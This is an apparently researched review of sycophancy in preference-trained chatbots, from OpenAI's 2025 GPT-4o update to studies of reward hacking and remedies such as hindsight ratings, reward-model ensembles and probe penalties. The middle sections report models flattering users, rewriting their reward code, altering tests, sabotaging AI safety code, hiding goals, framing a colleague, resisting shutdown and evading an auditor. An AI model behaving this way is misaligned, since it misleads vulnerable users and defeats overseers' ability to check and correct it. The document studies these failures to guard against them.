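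Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update, kept a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, and tested these on users. A version known internally as HH did best. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day.

This procedure resembles best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single answers. Users' approval influenced both the training of each candidate and the choice between candidates. Even without a thumbs signal in the reward, the company could have ended up with the most flattering version, because an A/B test that measures preference and return visits gives flattery an advantage.

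The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The newspaper reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI may be describing formal test reports and the newspaper informal discussion, since OpenAI also says staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

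Anthropic had developed a suitable test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of its release process.

### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

OpenAI knew directly what it had changed in the training, what its tests showed and why it released the update. Its explanation of the cause is an inference, and the company presented it as one. In its detailed post, OpenAI called it an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part", and said that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. In its first post, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and had not mentioned the other changes.

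The most direct test would have been to train the same update without the thumbs signal and measure its sycophancy, but neither post reports doing this. The rollback couldn't isolate the cause because it removed all the changes at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They report that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on conversations that users had liked. This supports the company's explanation, but it comes from people inside the company, and the article gives no measurements.

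Some of the sycophancy came before the April update. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, and described it as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. If the thumbs signal first appeared in the April update, it can't explain the sycophancy of the March version. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

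The explanation is still plausible, since Cheng and colleagues measured a preference for flattering advice. The evidence is weaker on how much of the April change came from the thumbs signal rather than the rest of the update.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it might block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, based on testers' impressions even if the A/B results looked good. It planned an early-access phase for users who wanted to give feedback, and said it would announce even small updates, because it had released this update without much explanation.

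OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs ratings. It said it was revising how it collects feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help with advice that sounds good at first but turns out badly. Whether it does depends on how the company measures satisfaction, because users had also returned more often to HH, the version it had to withdraw.

Commercial pressure to keep users coming back continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

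### The users most at risk

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital, and three died. The April update was available for only a few days, so most of these conversations must have involved other versions. We also can't tell from these cases whether user ratings had taught the chatbot to answer as it did.

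They do raise the question of how many users are unusually vulnerable to validation. In a sample of conversations after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. Mental health professionals told the newspaper that more people could be at risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

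Neither figure measures how many people would reward a false or harmful answer, but both give a sense of scale. With the ratings from the café example, if exploitable users made up 0.07% of all users, a cue would have to be about 1,700 times as common among them as among other users. It would have to be 23 times as common if they made up 5%, and 7 times as common if they made up 15%.

Vulnerable users may also supply more than their share of ratings. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month, and those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The newspaper's report doesn't establish whether heavy use caused these outcomes or resulted from them. If 0.07% of users each rated ten times as many conversations as other users did, they would supply about 0.7% of the ratings.

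### Sycophancy in later models

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main model (64% lower) and 4 for the version that reasons before answering (72% lower). A companion table, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, shows that sycophancy in real use fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, according to preliminary results. These figures presumably come from OpenAI, since outsiders can't run A/B tests on its customers.

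Even in real use, a large drop in the average rate of sycophancy can hide a lack of progress for a small group of users. Suppose the share of answers that were sycophantic fell by 70%, from 10% to 3%. If 2% of users still received sycophantic answers every time, they would account for two of the remaining three percentage points, and the rate for everyone else would be about 1%.

Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it failed to pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that the new model was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". When it updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it also introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health.

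Anthropic has reported a similar improvement. In Petri, a set of automated tests, its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online fact-checking note that cites the company's announcement.

Results on another test, the public sycophancy benchmark SYCON-Bench, are less encouraging. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* lists April 2026 results, with sycophancy rates of 68% for Gemini 3 Flash and 53% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The older GPT-4o had a rate of 34%, and Llama 4 Scout had 16%. If each rate comes from 100 examples, as the title suggests, its margin of error is about 10 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o.

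This ranking conflicts with the other scores for OpenAI's models, though it involves a later model, GPT-5.2, and possibly a different version of GPT-4o. The tests may also measure different things, since a chatbot can become less gushing but still give way when a user insists on a false claim. So a single score from a developer can't show whether sycophancy has declined in general.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is newer than any of the models in these comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI built these tests from unusually difficult conversations and cautions that the scores don't show how often problems occur in ordinary use. Emotional reliance is also a different problem from sycophancy, since a chatbot can avoid presenting itself as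 a substitute for a teenager's friends and still praise an adult's bad business plan.

In TechRadar's undated article *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, a journalist describes five informal tests that give some idea of how a more recent version of ChatGPT handles such requests. The chatbot refused to accept a myth about the brain even after she claimed to have researched the subject, and it advised her against leaving a secure job to build an app without funding, a plan or technical skills. But when she asked it to judge her intelligence from their conversation, it rated her "clearly above average" and argued for this in detail, then added that it couldn't really tell.

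## Whether learned exploits spread to other tasks

A chatbot that has learned to flatter its users may also have learned to look for whatever raises its score. Developers need to know whether it has, because tests for known tricks can miss new ones. Williams and colleagues saw some spread between tasks in their simulations, where a chatbot trained only on the advice task also lied about failed bookings.

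Most studies of this question take the reward from a written rule or from running tests on a program instead of from ratings, which makes cheating easier to identify. A policy trained against a reward model may behave differently.

### From flattery to reward tampering

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained an Anthropic model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In the first, it earned reward by agreeing with a user's politics. In a later one, it could edit a checklist to make unfinished work appear complete. The final task, which they used only for testing, gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward.

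In 32,768 attempts at the final task, the model rewrote its reward 45 times, or 0.14% of the time. In seven of these cases it also altered a test that could have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Its true rate could still be as high as about 0.003%, but that is too low for chance to explain the difference.

Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it, and adding harmlessness training did not prevent it. Learning to flatter can therefore lead a model to tamper, but this model rarely did. Because the researchers designed each task to reward gaming, the experiment provides little evidence about flaws that a reward model picks up from real ratings.

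### Flaws the model had only read about

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to preference-based training in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. Two of these supposed biases, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), are a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate, and a penalty for a particular feature of the programming language Kotlin. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on most of the 52 biases, and finally to hide that it was doing so.

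The model also acted on biases left out of the second stage. It seems to have learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, rather than a list of separate habits. But the documents had described those biases too, so the model applied flaws it had read about rather than discovering new ones. The biases were also fictional, so the model had not learned to add chocolate from a real reward model. Ordinary chatbots may be in a similar position with real biases, since researchers have published a lot about reward models' preference for long answers and lists.

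Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that found it had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. The successful teams searched the training data for documents about reward models. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and got the model to write the user's side of a conversation, where it revealed more.

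Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a similar model for others to study. The method in *Diff Mining* looks for words that fine-tuning has made a model more likely to use. For a model with these 52 biases, the top words included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI", which pointed to both the individual biases and their common theme.

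### Between coding and flattery

The most direct evidence on learned rewards comes from *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026). They trained policies to find exploits in reward models, using open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One policy trained only on programming, where it could cheat by writing the expected outputs into its code or manipulating the tests. Its sycophancy, measured by how it responded when users disputed correct answers, rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy also raised cheating on programming tasks, from 4.2% to 28.3%.

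Training on sycophancy, length and programming exploits together raised sycophancy to 68.9%. Training on programming exploits alone also had a large effect, raising sycophancy about two thirds as much.

Unlike in ordinary RLHF, however, the policy also earned reward for getting past an auditor, a second network trained to detect exploits, so it practiced evading oversight as well as scoring highly with a reward model. The starting rates come from the model before this training. A model trained on the same programming tasks with a reliable reward would be a better comparison, since some of the extra sycophancy may be a side effect of training heavily on code.

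An auditor trained on sycophancy could detect length exploits fairly well, and one trained on length exploits could detect sycophancy, with scores of 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Detection transferred less well between programming exploits and the other two, with scores of only 0.55 to 0.62. The auditor thus picked up little similarity between cheating on programs and flattery, even though learning one made the other more common.

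### Written rules and program tests

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained four models, including GPT-4.1, by imitation rather than with a reward. The models learned from about a thousand conversations in which an assistant gamed a harmless task, for instance by filling an answer with the keywords that a grader would count. They then gamed new tasks. They preferred less knowledgeable graders when given a choice, and when asked to write their own reward functions, they wrote ones that gave them high scores. GPT-4.1 also produced harmful answers unrelated to grading, such as advice to poison a husband, and tried to avoid being shut down. Researchers call this wider change emergent misalignment.

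In Anthropic's study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through invented documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks that came from Anthropic's real training and on which the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program before the tests ran, with a code that signalled success.

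As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour on other tests got worse. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding those goals. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models learned to cheat in most runs, even when their instructions told them not to, but the wider effects were inconsistent. The rate of misaligned behaviour, averaged over six tests, was 4 to 6.4% in the most misaligned runs that used instructions alone and 5.7 to 12.8% in the most misaligned runs with documents.

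Those averages depend heavily on one scenario, in which the model could frame a colleague. In the run with the 12.8% average, the model framed the colleague 65% of the time, which accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. The result is therefore better evidence of one serious failure than of a generally malicious model.

Exploits themselves seem to spread more reliably between programming tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that required combining numbers to reach a target. The models could also edit the puzzle or the test that checked the answer. After training, the researchers gave three of the models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for the worst model and from 3% to 38% for another.

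The models also cheated differently on HumanEval, where they copied the expected answers into their code, than on the puzzles, where they had typically rewritten the test so that it always passed. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit the reward rather than a single technique.

A decline in the model's honest programming can't explain much of the increase. The 41% counts only solutions that passed, so it could rise if fewer honest solutions passed. But if 4 in 100 passing solutions originally cheated, the number of honest ones would have to fall from 96 to about 6 to produce the same share.

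Whether learned exploits spread also depends on the model. EleutherAI trained models on some exploits and tested them on others. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models cheated more on the new exploits whether or not anyone asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked.

### Whether the training material caused the spread

The four best-known studies all helped their models learn exploits. Denison and colleagues' model practised milder exploits first, Marks and colleagues' read about the biases, Taylor and colleagues' copied examples, and Anthropic's learned about the cheats from its instructions or from documents. These models may have misbehaved because of what they had read or copied, and a policy that found an exploit by itself might learn only that exploit.

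Denison and colleagues presented their series of tasks as artificial and did not claim that ordinary training would lead to tampering. Marks and colleagues built their model to test auditors, so they needed to choose its objective themselves. Taylor and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and said it needed confirmation with more realistic tasks and training.

Anthropic has a stronger answer, because its documents alone did not make the model more misaligned. Misalignment rose when the model learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues add that documents about reward hacking could easily get into a model's ordinary training text and may already have. But in two of their four models, the documents did raise misalignment before any reinforcement learning.

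Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and described the cheats in the instructions. The model became more misaligned in runs where it learned to cheat but not in runs where it did not, so knowing about the cheats was not enough to increase misalignment.

They also tried to prevent the spread by first training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then described reward hacking more favourably, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, the chance of those four runs having the four highest scores would be 1 in 126.

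In another experiment, models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views expressed those views after learning to cheat. So the objection is partly right. Cheating triggers the wider change in a model, but the documents it was trained on affect the form that change takes.

Khalifa and colleagues provide the best evidence on the spread of cheating itself. Two of their eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning without seeing any examples. Most of the others cheated only after imitating solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, so a company could copy such examples by accident. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions from the most susceptible model's data, its cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

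### What reduced the spread

Anthropic found three ways to reduce the wider misalignment: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The third, called inoculation prompting, cut the misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated on nearly every task. This is probably because training a model to cheat with permission doesn't teach it that it is dishonest.

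Jose and Stastny got a similar result, with misalignment scores close to those of models that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues did not find a clear benefit, but they agreed with a reader that their misalignment rates were too low, and their error bars too wide, for them to conclude much.

Some apparent successes in preventing harmful behavior from spreading only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions. But when a user said she was bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

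The pattern was similar when a fifth of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were good chats. Misaligned answers were very rare on standard questions but made up 22.3% of answers when the instructions resembled a programming task. Inoculation prompts and innocent instructions with similar wording could also become cues for misaligned answers. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own answers, a setup closer to reinforcement learning.

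These experiments trained models to imitate bad examples rather than to maximise a reward. Still, the results suggest that developers testing whether an exploit has spread should include cues from the original training. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, for example, passed general tests but encouraged harm when it detected an exploitable user.

### From program tests to human raters

Results from programming tasks probably overstate how far learned flattery would spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. Much of a model's training text describes rigging a test as dishonest, and Jose and Stastny's experiments suggest that such associations drive the spread. Flattery has a milder reputation and is often taken for kindness, so learning it should be less likely to make a policy generally dishonest.

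*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Open models were trained to imitate sycophantic answers and tested for deception, harmful answers and other signs of misalignment, which increased by less than five percentage points. The models were trained by imitation rather than with a reward, but so was GPT-4.1 in *School of Reward Hacks*, where the wider effects were obvious.

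Baek and colleagues also taught the models to write Python code in a particular style when they appeared to be under evaluation, then checked whether the models used that style more for requests that sounded like an AI researcher's than for those that sounded like an ordinary user's. Three of the four models became significantly better at this distinction after learning to be sycophantic. The same skill could help a chatbot work out which users will reward flattery, though Baek and colleagues did not test that.

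## Which remedies work, and how far

An exploit that spreads to new tasks is hard to catch with tests, so it would be better to remove whatever rewards it. Reward ceilings are meant to do this by limiting the scores. Williams and colleagues used safety data and filters, which often failed and in one setting led to subtler harm. Other remedies change the raters, how their ratings are pooled, the reward model, the reward or the training algorithm.

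### Rating after the consequences

The café owner would judge the advice about her second branch better a year after opening it, but a developer can't wait a year for each rating or risk people's businesses to get it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcome instead. After the user has talked to the chatbot and made a decision, a language model predicts what will happen, and the evaluator sees this prediction before rating the conversation.

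An ordinary rater has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the advice itself affects her guess, so the chatbot can get a higher rating by making her too optimistic. The model that simulates the outcome doesn't have access to the conversation, so although its predictions may be wrong, the chatbot can't make them more favorable by sounding more encouraging.

Liang and colleagues tested this on chatbots that recommended products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, only the chatbot could see the prices and features of the three products. Buying a product without the feature the user needed scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so at most 1. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the users, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings.

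With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while this measure of utility fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility both rose. Two hundred people then tried chatbots trained in these two ways, with half of them using each:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
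|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a company that measured only immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to choose the better one.

The shopping task suits the method because the simulator only has to check whether a product has a feature, whereas for the café it would have to predict the rent problem. Suppose an exploitable owner rates validation 9 but would lower this to 2 after seeing the branch fail, and rates honest advice 4 either way. If the simulator predicts failure with probability q, validation scores 9 − 7q on average. This is below 4 only when q is above about 71%, so with a less certain simulator, validation still scores higher than honest advice.

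People who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products, so this kind of hindsight would miss a case from Williams and colleagues' simulations in which a booking assistant hid a software error by talking users out of booking. The method also can't help with flattery that has no consequences to simulate, such as praise for a poem. On a general sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight 0.667. These differences are small compared with those in the shopping task.

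### Seeing and checking more

Some raters err because they can't see what the chatbot did. In the NumPy example based on Lang and colleagues' analysis, skipping the installation looks good because it leaves the same log as a successful installation. If the normal log also recorded successes, the rater would value the normal installation at its true 2 points and skipping it at 0. Training would then favour the normal installation, whether the rater was trusting or sceptical.

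Helping raters check answers is less certain to work when the answers are hard to judge. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment could consult the passage or run the program, but they still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. A tool that verifies quotations makes inventing them riskier, but it can't show whether a genuine quotation supports the argument.

### Pooling ratings from strategic raters

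A developer who pools ratings also has to consider raters who misreport their preferences to gain influence. Suppose one rater cares only about praise and another only about accuracy. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on praise and 0 on accuracy. If both raters are honest, A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.375, so A wins.

Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as she likes praise. A then seems worth nothing to her, and its average falls to 0.25. B wins, and she gets three quarters of a point of praise instead of half. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) use the numbers in this example in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to show that an existing pooling method can reward lying. They also prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad.

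A pooling method is strategyproof if no rater can get a policy she likes better by misreporting her preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method gives k raters at most 1/k of the average benefit they would get from the best policy. For the 40 or so contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, that limit is 2.5%. The proof uses a theorem from voting theory that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

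One compromise is to estimate a separate reward function for each rater and take the median weight on each feature. An extreme rater can't move the median far, however much she exaggerates. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method scores each policy using the least favourable median weights consistent with the data. A rater can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as she supplies more comparisons.

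The cost in accuracy appears in the bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy, the bound is

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons from each rater. The first term shrinks as raters are added, but the second grows. To keep the second term constant while doubling the number of raters, a developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

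Using the median also discards information about how much something matters. In the college-advice example, mentioning the Pell Grant adds 3.2 points on average but subtracts 1 point for the median rater, so a chatbot trained on the median would learn to leave the grant out.

Most exploitable raters presumably reward flattery because they sincerely like it. A median would limit their influence if they were a small minority, but not if most raters shared their taste. The method also needs enough comparisons from each person to estimate their preferences separately, and a user who occasionally clicks a thumbs-up button doesn't provide enough. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs rather than experiments, and the proofs assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features.

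### Several reward models instead of one

If a flaw is peculiar to one reward model, a developer can detect it by training several and comparing their scores. The models in such an ensemble may differ in the random starting point of their training or in the order of the data. Suppose five reward models each score a candid answer at 0.5. One of them scores a flattering answer with jargon at 3, and the other four score it at 0. The last column shows what happens if all five make the same mistake:

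| Score used in training | Candid answer | Jargon, overrated by one model | Jargon, overrated by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Average minus standard deviation | 0.5 | −0.6 | 3 |
| Lowest score | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

When only one model overrates the jargon, the plain average still ranks it higher, but the two cautious rules don't. None of these rules helps when all the models overrate it.

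Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured quality with a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done. With best-of-N selection, they saw no overoptimisation under cautious rules for combining the ensemble's scores. Averaging the scores led to overoptimisation when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it completely also required a small KL penalty.

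In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the members share some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text) than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, some hacks scored well with every member. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, for example, penalised expressions of doubt, so combining them would not protect an honest answer that began with one.

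Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a network with three output layers that reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), another comparison found that ensembles built from small trainable add-ons resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their output layers. Neither design gives the ensemble members different raters to learn from.

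Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between two reward models indicates a bad answer. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was only −0.05 for ordinary answers, but −0.70 for strange answers they generated to fool one of the models. Penalising disagreement can therefore catch nonsense, but it adds noise when a developer is choosing between ordinary answers, which flattering advice usually resembles.

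### Training on answers that fool the reward model

A developer can also search for a reward model's mistakes and correct them before training the policy. Bukharin and colleagues automated the search by training a separate language model as an attacker. It earned

score from the target − λ × score from a second reward model

as long as the target scored its answer above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt. They tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the attacker gained most from answers that the second model scored very low.

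The attacks exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed the mistake in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they checked, respectively.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these answers to its training data, each paired with an ordinary answer labelled as better, without needing new human ratings. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving on the original policy for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. In their synthetic test, peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that policies could train safely for longer. The process took 672 processor-hours instead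 of 224.

RRM, a simpler method that trains the reward model to reject answers taken from other prompts, was also strongly competitive in their tests. The two methods can be combined.

The attack is poorly suited to finding flattery. Suppose both reward models were trained on ratings from people who liked flattery, and both score a flattering answer at 2. With λ at 10, the attacker's reward for that answer is 2 − 20 = −18. Its reward for gibberish that scores 2 with the target and −1 with the second model is 2 + 10 = 12. The search therefore moves away from any flaw the two models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that exploit such flaws.

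### A penalty for agreement

A developer who already knows that the problem is agreement with false beliefs can subtract something from the reward for it. Shapira and colleagues worked out how much. They require the trained policy to agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy did. Of all the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that training produces it if the reward becomes

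corrected reward = reward − λ × A

where A is 1 if the answer endorses a false belief in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty needed is

λ = max(0, log(W₁ / W₀) / pressure)

Here each answer has weight e^(pressure × reward). W₁ is the average weight of the base policy's agreeing answers, and W₀ is the average weight of its corrections. If agreement always scores 1 and correction always scores 0, the penalty is exactly 1 at any pressure.

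The jargon example is less simple, because a few of the flattering answers score far above the candid ones. At a pressure of 2, W₁ is about 21.1 and W₀ about 2.7, so λ is log(7.8)/2, or 1.03. The results at three levels of pressure are:

| Pressure | Penalty needed | Flattery without penalty | Flattery with penalty | Jargon answers with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 9% | 9% | 1.8% |
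| 2 | 1.03 | 46% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 1.75 | 99% | 10% | 10% |

The penalty keeps the share of flattering answers at the base policy's 10%, but the flattery gets worse. One flattering answer in twenty contained the jargon before training, and nearly all do at a pressure of 2 or more. A developer would also have to recalculate the penalty after changing the strength of optimisation.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. But agreement could still rise sharply on a small, targeted set of prompts. If it fell from 10% to 9% on 98% of prompts and rose to 59% on the other 2%, the average would still be 10%.

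The method depends on detecting agreement reliably. The detector has to identify when the user's belief is false, unless the developer restricts the penalty to prompts where this is already known. It also has to catch endorsements that are only hinted at. Suppose flattery scores 1, candour scores 0, and the detector misses one flattering answer in ten. With the penalty of 1 and a pressure of 4, the missed answers keep their full advantage, and flattery rises from 10% to 41%. That is still below the 86% without a penalty, but after training, most of the flattery is the kind the detector misses.

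Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit the detector's errors. Their correction is a theoretical result that they have not tested in training, and it does not remove any sycophancy the base policy already had.

### Detecting sycophancy inside the reward model

One possible detector is a linear probe, which reads a network's internal activity. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on the activity of a reward model as it processed sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. They used about 400 examples in total, and one version reached 94% accuracy on held-out examples. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward:

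new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

They set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward across answers to the same prompt.

In one test, researchers asked Starling, an open chatbot trained with reinforcement learning, for feedback on 300 poems. The user said she liked the poem, said she disliked it, or gave no opinion. The feedback was more positive than the no-opinion version 70% of the time when she said she liked the poem and 7% of the time when she said she disliked it, a gap of 63 points. A chatbot that ignored her opinion would have a gap near zero.

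With best-of-N selection on the original scores of a reward model called UltraRM, the gap widened as N increased, but it narrowed when the penalty was added. Starling's reward model already reduced sycophancy without the penalty, and did so faster with it. Reward models trained on preference data don't always reward flattery, so developers should measure the problem before correcting it.

This was a mild test of the penalty. N went up only to 32, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.5, and no policy was trained on the new reward. The test task also resembled the probe's training data, which included feedback on other poems. Papadatos and Freedman did not establish how much the penalty reduces general performance. They warn that probes can be brittle, and the probe that Wen and colleagues tried did little better than guessing on their trained policy.

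Methods for detecting sycophancy have continued to improve. Bohacek (2026) reports in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* that linear features of a model's activity detect sycophancy as well as or better than a language model judge, with less computing power. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) examines similar signals when a chatbot abandons a correct answer after the user expresses doubt. A detector that is accurate on a fixed set of answers may be less accurate once a policy has trained against it.

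### Stopping early

If answers improve at first and then get worse, a developer can stop training near the peak. Stopping early adds no expense, but the proxy reward keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Bukharin and colleagues point out that human checks are expensive and can easily miss small declines. In their experiments, policies trained on ordinary reward models peaked after only about 50 steps in one setting and 80 in another.

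Stopping training early is even less reliable when the flaw is in the raters. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained began encouraging harm within a few rounds, while their average ratings rose.

### A stricter penalty for rare answers

The KL penalty can fail because it increases only slightly when a very rare answer becomes much more common. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends the chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead. This divergence averages the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, over the answers the new policy gives, and then subtracts 1. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the same ratios, so an answer that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 under KL and 999 under χ².

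In the heavy-tailed example of catastrophic Goodhart, the policy gains 2 points from increasingly rare answers. As the threshold rises from 100 to 10,000, the KL divergence falls from 0.18 to 0.004, but the χ² divergence rises from about 400 to about 40,000. A χ² penalty would therefore rule out this particular exploit.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the base policy's answers, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. Then

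gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the same proxy gain required a χ² of 4, the bound would fall to −0.25 and no longer guarantee an improvement.

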